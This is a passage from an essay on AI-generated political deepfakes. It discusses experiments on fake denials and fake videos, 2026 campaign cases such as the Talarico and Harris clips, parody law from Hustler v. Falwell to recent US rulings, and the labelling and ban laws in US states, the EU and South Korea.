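The best direct test is *The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they described real scandals involving politicians and then showed some participants an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. This false denial either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or rallied supporters against the opponents who were supposedly behind the story. Both versions raised support for the politician more than an apology or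 silence did. They worked against written reports but mostly failed when participants could watch a video of the scandal. The denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

Rini's backstop was still in place when the researchers ran these experiments. Of the results, I least expect the one for video to last, because the experiments came before assistants could produce lifelike clips with sound on request. I would like to see someone repeat the experiments with voters who have lived through the 2026 campaign.

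In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in the UK a fake video of Barack Obama voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele. Some saw a short excerpt, and others saw the whole video, which ends by revealing the trick. The excerpts left more people unsure whether the video was real, and people who were unsure tended to trust news on social media less. If a caption works like the reveal, a labeled fake does less of this damage than an unlabeled one.

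Synthetic media may do some harm to trust in recordings even when it is labeled, since, as de Ruiter notes, an honest label still shows people how good fakes have become. It also poses a more specific risk to the politician's constituents. If a labeled fake confession by the governor circulates around the state in September and a genuine recording of a bribe surfaces in October, the governor can claim that the recording is another fake with the label cropped out.

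The defender is right that one user's clip hardly matters when voters have already seen hundreds. But an assistant answers the same kind of request many times, so its choice is closer to a policy and could have a noticeable effect. The main weakness of the objection about trust is that it applies to every realistic clip. The Spanish message in request D shows people what the technology can do just as well as the fake confession does, and so does every film that makes an actor look younger. Request E does too, although a lesson on spotting fakes might do enough good to outweigh the harm. I would count damage to trust as a small harm of every realistic clip, which a good enough purpose can outweigh, and look elsewhere for what is wrong with request A.

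### Real words, invented performance

The Talarico ad is a hard case because it contains few invented words. According to the transcript the NRSC published, they amount to half a dozen remarks, such as "So true, so true" and "Should have been a preacher", placed between Talarico's real posts. Without them, the ad would fit request C.

The complaint about invented words would then largely disappear. Campaigns can legitimately quote their opponents, and a narrator could have read every post aloud without anyone objecting to the use of AI. The complaint about consent would remain, because Talarico chose to publish the posts but did not agree to perform them five years later in the other side's ad.

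Whether that matters depends on what the performance adds. If it added nothing, the committee could have had the narrator read the posts. Farid says that seeing the candidate read them "lands differently," which suggests that the performance adds a good deal, and that added effect comes from the invented part.

The ad creates a false sense of time. The fake Talarico appears to endorse the posts in March 2026, with evident pleasure. Talarico himself had just told The New York Times that he stood by the principles but "probably would have said them differently" now, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The ad also leaves out the context. After three mass shootings that targeted Black, Latino and Asian Americans, Talarico wrote that radicalized white men were the greatest domestic terrorist threat. He linked to an article about a Department of Homeland Security report from Donald Trump's first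 term that had found white supremacists to be the deadliest such threat. A narrator could have left this out too, and campaigns often quote out of context, but a narrator reading an old post does not look like the candidate choosing to say it again today.

A caption could address much of this if it said more than "AI-generated". For example, "Talarico's posts from 2021, read by an AI copy without his agreement" would tell viewers that the posts are real but the reading is staged. In *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, the advocacy group Public Citizen described the ad's actual label as "all but invisible" and more like an admission of wrongdoing than an effort at transparency.

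### Candidates who clone themselves

In December 2023, while former Pakistani prime minister Imran Khan was in prison, his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf, held an online rally because the authorities were obstructing its ordinary rallies. Towards the end, the party played a four-minute speech in a clone of Khan's voice. Agence France-Presse reported that Khan had sent notes through his lawyers, that the party had rewritten them in his speaking style, and that a caption identified the "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes". The party used the clone again to claim victory after the February 2024 election.

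This case fits easily within de Ruiter's account. She distinguishes between people who are unwilling to appear in footage and people who are unable to, and thinks the technology can serve the second group well, as when software restores the voice of someone who has lost it to illness. Khan was unable to appear because the state had jailed him. The clone gave him back some control over how the public heard him, which is what a deepfake made against someone's will takes away.

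Whether the words were Khan's is less clear. He approved notes, which were expanded into the speech. Unless he also saw the finished text, some of the sentences were his party's guess at what he would have said. Listeners had to trust the party on this, as they would with a written statement from prison. The caption was good because it made this clear by naming the source of the words as well as the source of the voice.

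An assistant that receives request D is in much the same position as those listeners. The user says the candidate has agreed to the Spanish message, but the assistant usually cannot tell whether that is true. Some companies require proof of consent or let only the person depicted use the likeness, as Google does with its avatars.

A label is still useful when the person depicted has consented. A charity campaign against malaria showed David Beckham appearing to speak nine languages, but it used other people's voices, and de Ruiter thinks viewers could easily see the trick. If a candidate uses a clone of their own voice to speak fluent Spanish, voters may conclude that the candidate speaks Spanish, even if every word is what the candidate wants to say.

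De Ruiter also describes a deepfake that is wrong even though it is clearly labeled and its subject consented. An extremist politician's team secretly commissions a recording in which the politician makes inflammatory statements about a minority. The aim is to stir up ethnic tension and win votes while the politician denies responsibility for the words, and the label contributes to the harm by providing the grounds for that denial.

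## Satire and parody

Derrick Van Orden's campaign called one of its fakes of Rebecca Cooke satire, and Dan Patrick's spokesperson called his ads about Vikki Goodwin "obvious parody". Both were responding to accusations of deceiving voters. It's a good defense if it is true, because a viewer who can see that a clip is a joke doesn't need a label to know that the scene never happened. So Request B, the governor in an absurd musical sketch, might be acceptable even without the label the user offered, and a label might only make it less funny.

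### Parody and hoaxes

A hoax is an invention that its maker presents as fact and wants people to believe. It can use the same material as satire or parody. For example, audio of the governor's cloned voice promising to tax the rain is satire when a comedian plays it on a comedy show, but a hoax when a prankster posts it as a leaked recording.

Satire differs from deception in whether a reasonable viewer would take the content as fact. That depends on how the audience comes across the clip, including its title and the account that posted it, and only indirectly on the maker's motives. A satirist can fool people without meaning to, and a hoax can be so badly made that everyone laughs at it. A reasonable viewer here means an ordinary person paying ordinary attention, since somebody will believe almost anything.

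A viewer of a parody may believe that the event shown really happened, for example that a governor sang a song, or that a claim made in it is true, for example that the governor takes bribes. Most arguments about whether a parody is "obvious" concern only the first belief, but a song that nobody mistakes for a real recording can still spread an accusation.

Parody is harder to distinguish from a hoax than other satire because it has to resemble its target. Challengers of Hawaii's deepfake law told the court that satire and parody draw their power from "proximity to the original". An impressionist can resemble a politician fairly closely, but the audience can see that it's an impression. A cloned voice and a generated face are so close to the original that the audience can recognize the joke only from its content.

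### How a joke does a label's work

When content is absurd enough, it works well as its own label. If a sketch shows the governor riding a giant lobster through the state capitol, cropping it or reposting it without its title doesn't remove the joke. The absurdity also makes it clear that the event didn't happen, which viewers have to infer from the label "AI-generated".

Absurdity signals satire only to viewers who know enough to get the joke and who see the absurd part. If a parody shows a governor singing in sequins for fifty seconds and then giving a solemn ten-second apology in an ordinary suit, anyone can cut out the apology and pass it off as real. An assistant can avoid this by keeping something impossible or ridiculous in every shot, which protects viewers better than a caption in the corner.

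But a large label can ruin the sketch. Much satire is deadpan, and part of the pleasure is realizing that it's a joke. A notice across the screen spoils that. Under Hawaii's law, a person who distributed "materially deceptive" election media could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, but in an image its letters had to be at least as large as the largest text already there. One of the plaintiffs, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI-generated picture of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". A disclaimer on that picture would have had to be at least as big as the lettering on the sign.

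Small labels do much less damage. The most famous parody in American law carried one.

### From Jerry Falwell to Kamala Harris

In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a fake advertisement for the liqueur Campari. Campari's real ads had celebrities talk about their "first time" drinking it, and the fake one had the television preacher Jerry Falwell describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom labeled it a parody not to be taken seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the ad as describing actual facts, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress.

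The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that public figures cannot recover for this kind of distress unless the publication contains a false statement of fact, made by someone who knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Falwell's lawyers had argued that the ad was too outrageous to deserve protection. Rehnquist replied that "outrageousness" depends on a jury's tastes and that political cartoonists have always tried to hurt their targets.

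Falwell objected strongly to his portrayal and still lost, so the decision counts against giving politicians a veto over parodies of themselves. But Hustler's ad was a page of text beside a photograph, and the jury had already found that no one could reasonably take it as fact. The Court therefore did not have to decide how to treat a parody that looks or sounds like a real recording.

A video about Kamala Harris brought that question to court. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published an altered version of one of her presidential campaign ads. He kept much of the real footage but replaced the narration with a clone of her voice, in which she appears to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". He labeled the video a parody in its title. Elon Musk, who owns X, reposted it there the same day without the title or any other notice, adding only the word "amazing"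 and a laughing emoji. His post drew more than 100 million views within days.

The label worked on Kohls's own post, but it was in the title and not in the video, so it disappeared when Musk reposted the file to a larger audience. Premise 4 of the argument, that whoever removes a label is responsible for what follows, would put the blame on Musk. He answered critics by saying that parody is legal in America, which was true but did not help people who saw the clip without knowing it was parody.

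California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote on X that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). That September he signed AB 2839, which let almost anyone who received a materially deceptive fake of a candidate sue over it. Satire and parody were exempt only if they carried a notice that they had been manipulated for that purpose. Kohls sued, joined by two other plaintiffs, including the satirical news site the Babylon Bee.

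### What the judge said about labels

In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for Kohls in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But because AB 2839 restricted political speech based on its content, the state also had to show that no less restrictive measure would work. Mendez thought that defamation law, fact-checking and public education might work, and that the state had not shown otherwise.

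He wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke." He considered the label compelled speech because it forced satirists to add a message they didn't want, even if it was called mere transparency. He also objected that the notice had to be so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos.

The state offered to drop AB 2839's rule on label size. Judge Mendez refused to save the law that way because what remained would have required labels on jokes but not on serious fakes meant to be believed. That is a fair objection to the law, and it would apply equally to an assistant that required labels on comedy but not on serious fakes.

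To win, the plaintiffs had to argue that their videos could be mistaken for real ones, which satirists usually deny. AB 2839 covered only media that would look authentic to a reasonable person, and California argued that it did not cover Kohls's video because parody does not claim to be an authentic record. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and noted that the state had earlier conceded that a voter might have believed the Harris video. The parody in Falwell's case was protected because nobody would believe it, but Mendez protected parodies that some people had believed, because the state's way of preventing such mistakes was too broad.

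His order protects only the people who sued from enforcement of the law, although his reasoning would apply to anyone. It also binds only the government. As Tej Munshi, a law student, points out in *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), the First Amendment governs state action, so a company is probably free to restrict what its own users generate. An assistant that adds a caption compels nobody, since the user can go elsewhere. But the reason behind the ruling, that a label changes a joke's message, still applies, and an assistant should take it into account when choosing the label's size and wording.

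### Hawaii, Minnesota and Montana

Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down Hawaii's law on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to apply to that year's elections. The Babylon Bee and O'Brien had sued there too, and both were unwilling to add the disclaimer. The state argued that no reasonable viewer could take the Bee's work as true because the Bee calls it satire. Park rejected this argument in her *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), noting that people had mistaken the Bee's headlines for news, that fact-checkers had examined them, and that some had later come true. The law had no exception for satire. She thought O'Brien's pictures, which looked remarkably like Green, would easily meet the law's test of what a reasonable viewer would believe.

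Park also heard evidence on whether correcting a fake works as well as banning it. The state's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a reply to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert answered that the same is true of written misinformation, and that crowd-sourced fact-checks reduce its spread. Park accepted counter-speech as a workable alternative. The experiments on John Carter and Christian Whittaker support the state's expert on stickiness, since viewers who had read a warning still thought the men guiltier than did people who had never heard the accusation. They do not show that a ban is the only remedy, which the state had to prove. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert welcomed the ruling as an important victory for satirical commentary.

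Minnesota's ban is still in force, but no court has ruled on whether it is constitutional. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued in 2024. Their complaint, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs Christopher Kohls & Mary Franson's Verified Complaint* (2024), describes American politics as a place where "lies, hysterics, and hyperbole are commonplace". Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court refused in February 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued, because Franson had waited 16 months to ask. Kohls had failed because the trial judge held that he had no standing to sue. The law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and he labels his videos as parody in the title.

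X has sued over the same law. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports that in December 2025 a judge rejected X's early attempt to block the law, finding that X had not shown the law could harm it. The state has since asked the court to dismiss X's amended case on similar grounds, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

The latest ruling concerns a Montana law that requires a disclosure on campaign deepfakes. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters sided with a political committee accused of breaking the law, as Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. Ambarian (2026) noted in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* that voters could therefore see more AI in ads in the remaining weeks of the campaign.

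### The European exception

The European Union requires disclosure for satirical deepfakes but applies looser rules to them. Article 50 of the AI Act requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. If the deepfake belongs to an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, they need only disclose that such content exists, in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A comedy program could probably meet this requirement with a line in its opening titles instead of a caption over the sketch.

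This resolves most of Mendez's complaint about size, but not his complaint about compulsion. Much depends on the word "evidently" in the European rule. Van Orden's campaign could call its clip satire, but somebody would still have to agree that this was evident. The Act also defines a deepfake as content that would falsely appear authentic or truthful, so a sketch with a giant lobster might not count as one. Private individuals acting for themselves are not deployers, so a user who makes request B for fun would not have to disclose anything under this article, whereas a campaign would.

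A label in the opening titles is easy to cut off, as the Harris video showed. The European rule therefore gives good protection to people who watch the original program but little to those who see a clip from it.

### People who miss the joke

All these rules rely on viewers being able to recognize a joke, and quite a few can't. In *The Irony of Satire* (2009), Heather LaMarre and colleagues showed 332 people a clip of Stephen Colbert, who was then playing a pompous conservative pundit. Liberals and conservatives found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to say that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said.

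Some readers also mistake written satire for real news. For *Too many people think satirical news is real* (2019), R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen asked Americans about false stories that had spread widely online. Twenty-three of the stories came from the Babylon Bee, and for eight of these, at least 15 percent of Republicans were confident the story was true. Democrats were fooled less often by stories from *The Onion*, though almost one in eight was certain that Donald Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway had questioned the value of the rule of law. Both groups tended to be fooled by jokes about the other side.

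The researchers' surveys asked about the stories' claims, so some people who believed a claim may never have seen the satirical article and may have heard the claim from a friend who had. That makes the result more relevant to a clip that people will repost and describe to one another.

Labeling satire helps, and it need not hurt satirists. In *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (2019), Garrett and Poulsen tested several notices on false political posts, in experiments with 218 and 610 people. The most effective notice identified the publisher as a self-described source of humor. It reduced belief and willingness to share, especially among people inclined to believe the post, and it annoyed them less than the other notices did. Notices from fact-checkers or other users had no clear benefit. People may resent being told by an outsider that they were fooled, but accept it from the satirist. So "Parody"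 may be a better caption for request B than "AI-generated".

None of these studies used AI video, where satire could be easier or harder to recognize. A governor in sequins is more obviously a joke than a one-sentence deadpan headline. But a lifelike clip lacks cues that readers of satire often rely on, such as a silly photomontage, and Lewis and colleagues found that viewers rarely notice a good deepfake unprompted. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune that many people mistake parody for real content because they are busy and scrolling quickly. She said people who make fake ads are too often "happy if they're taken literally".

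### Jokes from the 2026 campaign

Dan Patrick's ad is the mildest of the year's disputed cases. According to the San Antonio Current, it shows Vikki Goodwin, his Democratic opponent for lieutenant governor of Texas, as a spoilsport at a University of Texas football game, alongside fakes of James Talarico and Gina Hinojosa. Leggio (2026), in *In lieutenant governor race, Vikki Goodwin says Dan Patrick ads are illegal*, reports that Goodwin filed a police complaint. Patrick's campaign took the ads down.

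The spokesperson's defense, that the joke was obvious, is half convincing. The pun on Goodwin's shirt, "taxes" for "Texas", is in the style of a newspaper cartoon. But the rest of the scene is ordinary, since politicians do go to football games, and someone glancing at a phone could misread the shirt as "Texas" and believe that Goodwin had been a nuisance at a game. That false belief probably wouldn't lose her many votes, so a stronger defense of the ad is that it alleges little.

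The Talarico song is much more obviously a joke, but it is also more misleading. Nobody is likely to think that a Senate candidate put on a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and recorded a new version of "My Favorite Things". But the lyrics have him celebrate "changing the gender of all your offspring". Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, found that this misstates his position, since he said in an interview on 8 June that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. Citizens for Sanity, the group behind the song, drew on a 2023 interview in which he said he loved the trans children who had come to the state capitol to speak up for themselves. A viewer who knows the song is fake has no way to tell which parts exaggerate his views and which are made up.

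An "AI-generated" caption would do almost nothing about this. The consultants' foundation found that disclaimers make people distrust an ad's whole message, so FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) suggests that they might even make voters doubt the true part, that Talarico feels warmly towards trans children. The ad's makers may not mind much, since FiftyPlusOne speculates that such videos are meant less for undecided voters than for people who already agree and will share them.

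The videos about Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, are the easiest to defend, and they come closest to showing that a joke can make a label unnecessary. They put Pratt and his opponents into scenes inspired by comic books. Fans made many of them, and Pratt shared them without labels. Viewers could hardly mistake a comic-book fight for real footage, and the videos praise Pratt and mock his rivals much as a campaign song does.

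Two other ads help show the limits. Oregon's Secretary of State opened an investigation in July into AI ads by Jonathan Lockwood, a congressional candidate who had lost his primary. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) describes one in which Congresswoman Janelle Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek, their eyes glowing red, chase frightened children. That ad would probably not deceive anyone about an event, so a complaint under a deepfake law seems misplaced, even if the ad is in poor taste.

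In Tennessee, the American Exceptional Institute spent nearly $500,000 on a Nashville-area broadcast campaign against Marsha Blackburn, a senator then running for governor. Axios' *Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad* (2026) calls the ad's image of her obviously AI-generated. A jingle plays over the image, in which drug makers sing that "we paid Senator Marsha Blackburn to pass our bill". Her lawyer accused the group of making "knowingly false and defamatory accusations of bribery". Like request F, the ad looks little like a recording, and its words are close to those in request A.

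| Clip | Would viewers think the scene happened? | What claim might they believe anyway? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harris video, without its title | Some did | That Harris said these things about herself |
| Patrick's football ad | Some might, at a glance | That Goodwin spoiled a game |
| Talarico's song | Hardly anyone | That he wants to change the gender of all children |
| Pratt's comic-book scenes | Hardly anyone | Little that is factual |
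| Lockwood's red eyes | Hardly anyone | Little that is factual |
| Blackburn jingle | Hardly anyone | That she took money to pass a bill |

Under *Falwell*, the last row depends on whether the accusation is a false statement of fact, and setting it to music doesn't change that. The case would be different if the jingle had commented on something already established. John Cornyn's AI parody of the B-52's song "Love Shack" showed a man resembling Ken Paxton in a car with "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2", and his campaign said it was reminding Texans of Paxton's scandals, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated 'Love Shack' parody ad*. Similarly, a spokesperson for Kat Wall, the state house candidate whose ad ended with a parody notice, told The Texas Tribune that the campaign used AI only to make points it could document, and that it cited its sources. This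 is a good habit for any satire because it protects viewers from false accusations, which labels cannot fix.

### What an assistant can tell from a request

"It's obviously a parody" can mean that the content is absurd, that the style is unrealistic, or that the maker means to be funny. People conflate these claims, but one can easily be true without the others. The Talarico song has absurd content in a realistic style. A cartoon of the governor soberly admitting to a bribe has an unrealistic style, but its content is not absurd. A user can intend a plausible fake confession as a private joke among friends.

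Style is the simplest factor for an assistant to judge, because the assistant chooses it. If it draws the governor with a head three times too big, the clip won't look like real footage even after someone reposts or crops it. Someone could use another tool to make the cartoon realistic, but that would mean making a new fake, which is much more work than cropping out a caption. As the Blackburn ad shows, though, a clip that is clearly not a recording can still contain an accusation.

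An assistant can usually judge absurdity too, since it has the script and knows a lot about politics. It can easily recognize physically impossible events and behavior no politician would display in public, but exaggerated opinions are harder. One of the pictures that O'Brien wanted to post shows Donald Trump endorsing Josh Green, a Democrat. People who follow politics would see a joke about Green, but others could take the endorsement as real. Mendez used the example of a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might please some voters and alienate others. If Garrett and colleagues are right that people fall for jokes about the other side, the alienated voters may well be the ones who believe it.

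The assistant also doesn't know who will see the clip. A sensible check is to imagine a voter who has heard of the governor but knows little else, and who sees any five seconds of it without sound or title. If that voter could think the scene had happened, the absurdity is not enough to replace a label. The musical sketch in request B passes if the governor wears sequins throughout, but fails if the governor sits at a desk and the only joke is in the words.

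Users will cite humor more than any other purpose, but it is the hardest for an assistant to verify. Someone who wants a hoax has good reason to call it a parody and will give the same answer if asked again. Even a sincere answer is of limited use, because people who later see the clip may not know what the user intended. Kohls said he was joking, but many people who saw his video on Musk's account had no way to know that.

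Evidence of a user's intent is still useful when it points to deception. If a user asks for the governor's confession to be "so realistic that people will share it before they check", or asks for the joke to be removed in the next revision, an assistant should believe that they want to deceive people. That is a good reason to refuse even a fairly silly fake, though a user's claim to be joking can't make a plausible one safe.

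The assistant also doesn't need to determine the user's motives to deal with a claim inside a sketch. Suppose the user in request B adds a verse in which the governor thanks a named road-building company for the cash. The scene is just as absurd and the style is the same, but the sketch now contains the accusation from request A. The assistant can ask whether there is any public basis for the verse. If there isn't, it can offer to write one about the governor's actual record on roads instead, which would probably be funnier.

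## What election laws require: a label or no fake at all

Lawmakers have faced much the same question as an assistant that receives request A, and they have answered it in two ways. A disclosure law lets a campaign publish a realistic fake of its opponent if the fake carries a notice. A ban makes the fake illegal even with a notice, either before an election or all year round. A campaign that published the governor's confession with a caption would break a ban but comply with most disclosure laws, if the caption met their rules on wording and size.

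### Laws that accept a label

Most US states with laws on political deepfakes require disclosure. Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test* counts 31 states with such laws, based on Public Citizen's tracking. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* gives 28, but its source also works for Public Citizen, so the two counts probably date from different months. The remaining states leave disclosure to campaigns. *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) reports that AI-generated ads have run in both states, where campaigns do not have to tell voters about the AI.

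California's AB 2355, a separate law from the one Judge Mendez ruled against, requires political committees to include the exact notice "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Voters who read this under the fake clip of the governor confessing learn that AI was used, but they have to infer that the governor never confessed. Michigan's disclaimer, which states that the speech or conduct did not occur, would suit the clip better.

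A label's size and position matter as much as its wording. Hawaii's law, which Judge Park struck down, included a rule on lettering. A similar rule applied to video would probably have forced the NRSC to enlarge its faint caption. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide for advertisers from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the usual requirement as a clear, discernible label that people can see or hear. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata.

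Matthew Bierlein, a Republican state representative who co-sponsored Michigan's law, thinks it also discourages the worst fakes. He told Michigan Public (2026) that the state's jokey AI ads could easily have been realistic videos of the same people saying damning things. He may be right, but nobody knows what Michigan's campaigns would have made without the law.

FiftyPlusOne reports that many state laws apply only in the 60 or 90 days before a vote, and The Express Tribune reports that many cover campaigns but not ordinary social media users. A private person who posts the governor's fake confession may therefore have no legal duty to label it.

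No federal law specifically bans political deepfakes or requires them to be labeled. Ten days before the November midterms, Dale Leal reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that AI in politics was still unregulated at the federal level. The Federal Election Commission considered writing a rule in 2024 but decided against it. It concluded that the existing ban on candidates fraudulently posing as their opponents' campaigns applies whatever technology they use.

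Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, also accepts a label, but it covers deepfakes of anyone at any time of year and is not an election law. It divides the work of marking and disclosure between providers and deployers, and it requires clear disclosure by the time viewers first see or hear the content. The Act does not prescribe wording, but its timing rule seems to exclude a notice that appears only at the end of a video, where some American campaigns have put theirs.

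### Thirty days in Texas, ninety in South Korea

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) made it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and cause its publication or distribution within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The bill defines a deep fake video as one "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen. The offense is a Class A misdemeanor, which carries up to a year in jail.

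*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* lists Texas among the states with blanket prohibitions, but the ban is weaker than that suggests because its definition requires prosecutors to prove an intent to deceive. The bill does not mention labels, so a caption is not an automatic defense, but a large caption that stays up throughout is good evidence that the user did not intend to deceive. A user who posted the governor's confession with that caption might well be acquitted, though cropping the caption out first would make the defense much weaker. In practice, Texas may therefore work like a state that requires disclosure but doesn't specify the label.

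The law also covers only video, so a cloned voice reading a rival's posts (request C) falls outside it unless someone adds pictures. For the 2026 midterms, the 30 days began on 4 October. Freemon and Dial (2026) reported Vikki Goodwin's complaint about two of Patrick's AI ads on 22 September, 42 days before the vote, in *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick*. According to Leggio, Goodwin argued that state law bans deceptive video so close to an election. Under the bill's wording, though, the ads could have become an offense only if someone was still distributing them within the 30 days.

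The AI ads about James Talarico that PolitiFact examined in June came out months before the 30-day period began. Talarico, a state legislator, had already tried in 2025 to make the offense apply all year. His bill, *H.B. No. 2795*, would still have required an intent to deceive.

A time limit makes sense if the harm fades and the target has time to reply. In the Dutch team's experiment, opinions of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma mostly recovered within a week. The case for a limit is weaker when a fake shows an invented crime, because researchers have not yet measured how long people keep believing such a claim.

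Minnesota's ban is stricter. According to WashU Law, it forbids people to circulate unauthorized deepfakes of candidates with intent to injure them or influence an election, even with a disclosure. Because the ban depends on the candidate's consent, it fits de Ruiter's objection to deepfakes better than it fits premise 1. Consent has similar weight in Virginia, where, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, candidates can sue over an AI imitation of themselves much as they would over trademark infringement.

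South Korea's ban, Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act, is the most complete of these. Lawmakers passed it in December 2023. From 90 days before an election until election day, nobody may produce, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-made sound, images or video for election campaigning if they are "difficult to distinguish from reality." The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won (about $7,000 to $34,000). The English wording comes from *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) by Open Net Korea, which wants the Constitutional Court to strike the article down. The group objects that the ban covers a clip even if its content is true, the person shown has agreed to it and its maker has marked it as a deepfake.

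Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports that outside the 90 days, South Korean campaigns may use realistic AI material if they clearly label it "AI-generated". The table compares how these laws treat labels and the consent of the person shown.

| Law | Does a label make a realistic campaign fake lawful? | Does the depicted person's consent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, AB 2355 | Yes, in the required words | No, the ad still needs the label |
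| EU, Article 50 | Yes, as far as this law goes | No, the clip still needs the label |
| Texas, last 30 days | Perhaps, as evidence that nobody meant to deceive | Not by itself |
| Minnesota | No | Yes |
| South Korea, before the last 90 days | Yes | No, the clip still needs the label |
| South Korea, last 90 days | No | No |

### Why South Korea gave up on labels alone

South Korean lawmakers nearly chose a labeling rule for the whole campaign. AI was a popular campaign tool in the 2022 presidential election, when a cheeky AI avatar of the candidate Yoon Suk Yeol answered questions from the public. A few months later, when Yoon was president, some of his party's local candidates used an avatar of him in fake videos that appeared to show him endorsing them. The election commission could do little because the law contained no penalties for such videos.

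Korea JoongAng Daily reports that when a parliamentary committee discussed the problem in November 2023, its members first leaned towards allowing AI content with a clear label. Jang Dong-hyeok, then a member, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse, which helped move the committee to a ban.

Jang's argument is about enforcement more than harm. Officials who enforce a disclosure law must decide whether a caption is large enough, whether a clip is satire and whether a reasonable viewer would believe it. Under South Korea's ban, they mainly have to decide whether the clip is realistic, made with AI and meant for campaigning. In 2025 the election commission and an internet industry body told website operators that even the slightest possibility of misunderstanding made such a video illegal, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related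 to Presidential Election Prohibited*.

A simple rule has not kept fakes out of campaigns. By 20 May 2026, two weeks before local elections, the commission had asked for the deletion of 8,832 posts, issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and requested one investigation. A 440-member team looks for violations using detection software, but one official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the team struggles to find clips in private group chats. An AI-made picture of a man resembling the politician Cho Kuk, shopping in a market, got thousands of views before anyone established it was fake.

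The first reported penalties were also modest. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes fines of 5 million won each for two people. These are below the minimum fine for breaking the 90-day ban, so they were probably for missing labels outside that period.

The ban harms honest uses most. It would forbid request D, the candidate's own Spanish message, and a speech like Imran Khan's from prison, even if a campaign labeled them well. It also removes a reason to label, since a supporter who breaks the law anyway gains nothing by admitting the clip is fake. Open Net Korea argues that existing offenses already cover fakes that present false facts.

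A case from Ulsan supports that argument. A prospective candidate for mayor of one of the city's districts posted a fake news report that *Time* magazine had chosen him to lead the district. In February, before the 90 days had begun, the commission reported him to the police for spreading false information.

American voters may support a ban more than American law does. Greenwood reports a survey by the political consultants' foundation in which 95 percent of likely voters thought it unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84 percent objected even to a campaign cloning its own candidate. But people can find an ad unacceptable without wanting to make it a crime.

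### How many ads carry a notice

The Wesleyan Media Project, the research group that counted 220 AI ads, has published three tallies during the 2026 campaign. They cover ads on broadcast television, streaming television and the internet.

| Tally | Ads made at least partly with AI | Spending | Share with an AI disclaimer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
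| October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | 27% |

In the Fortune article *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Rogelberg (2026) states that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer. The figure covers the 220 ads in the October tally, which ran up to 11 October, not everything that campaigns and their supporters posted online.

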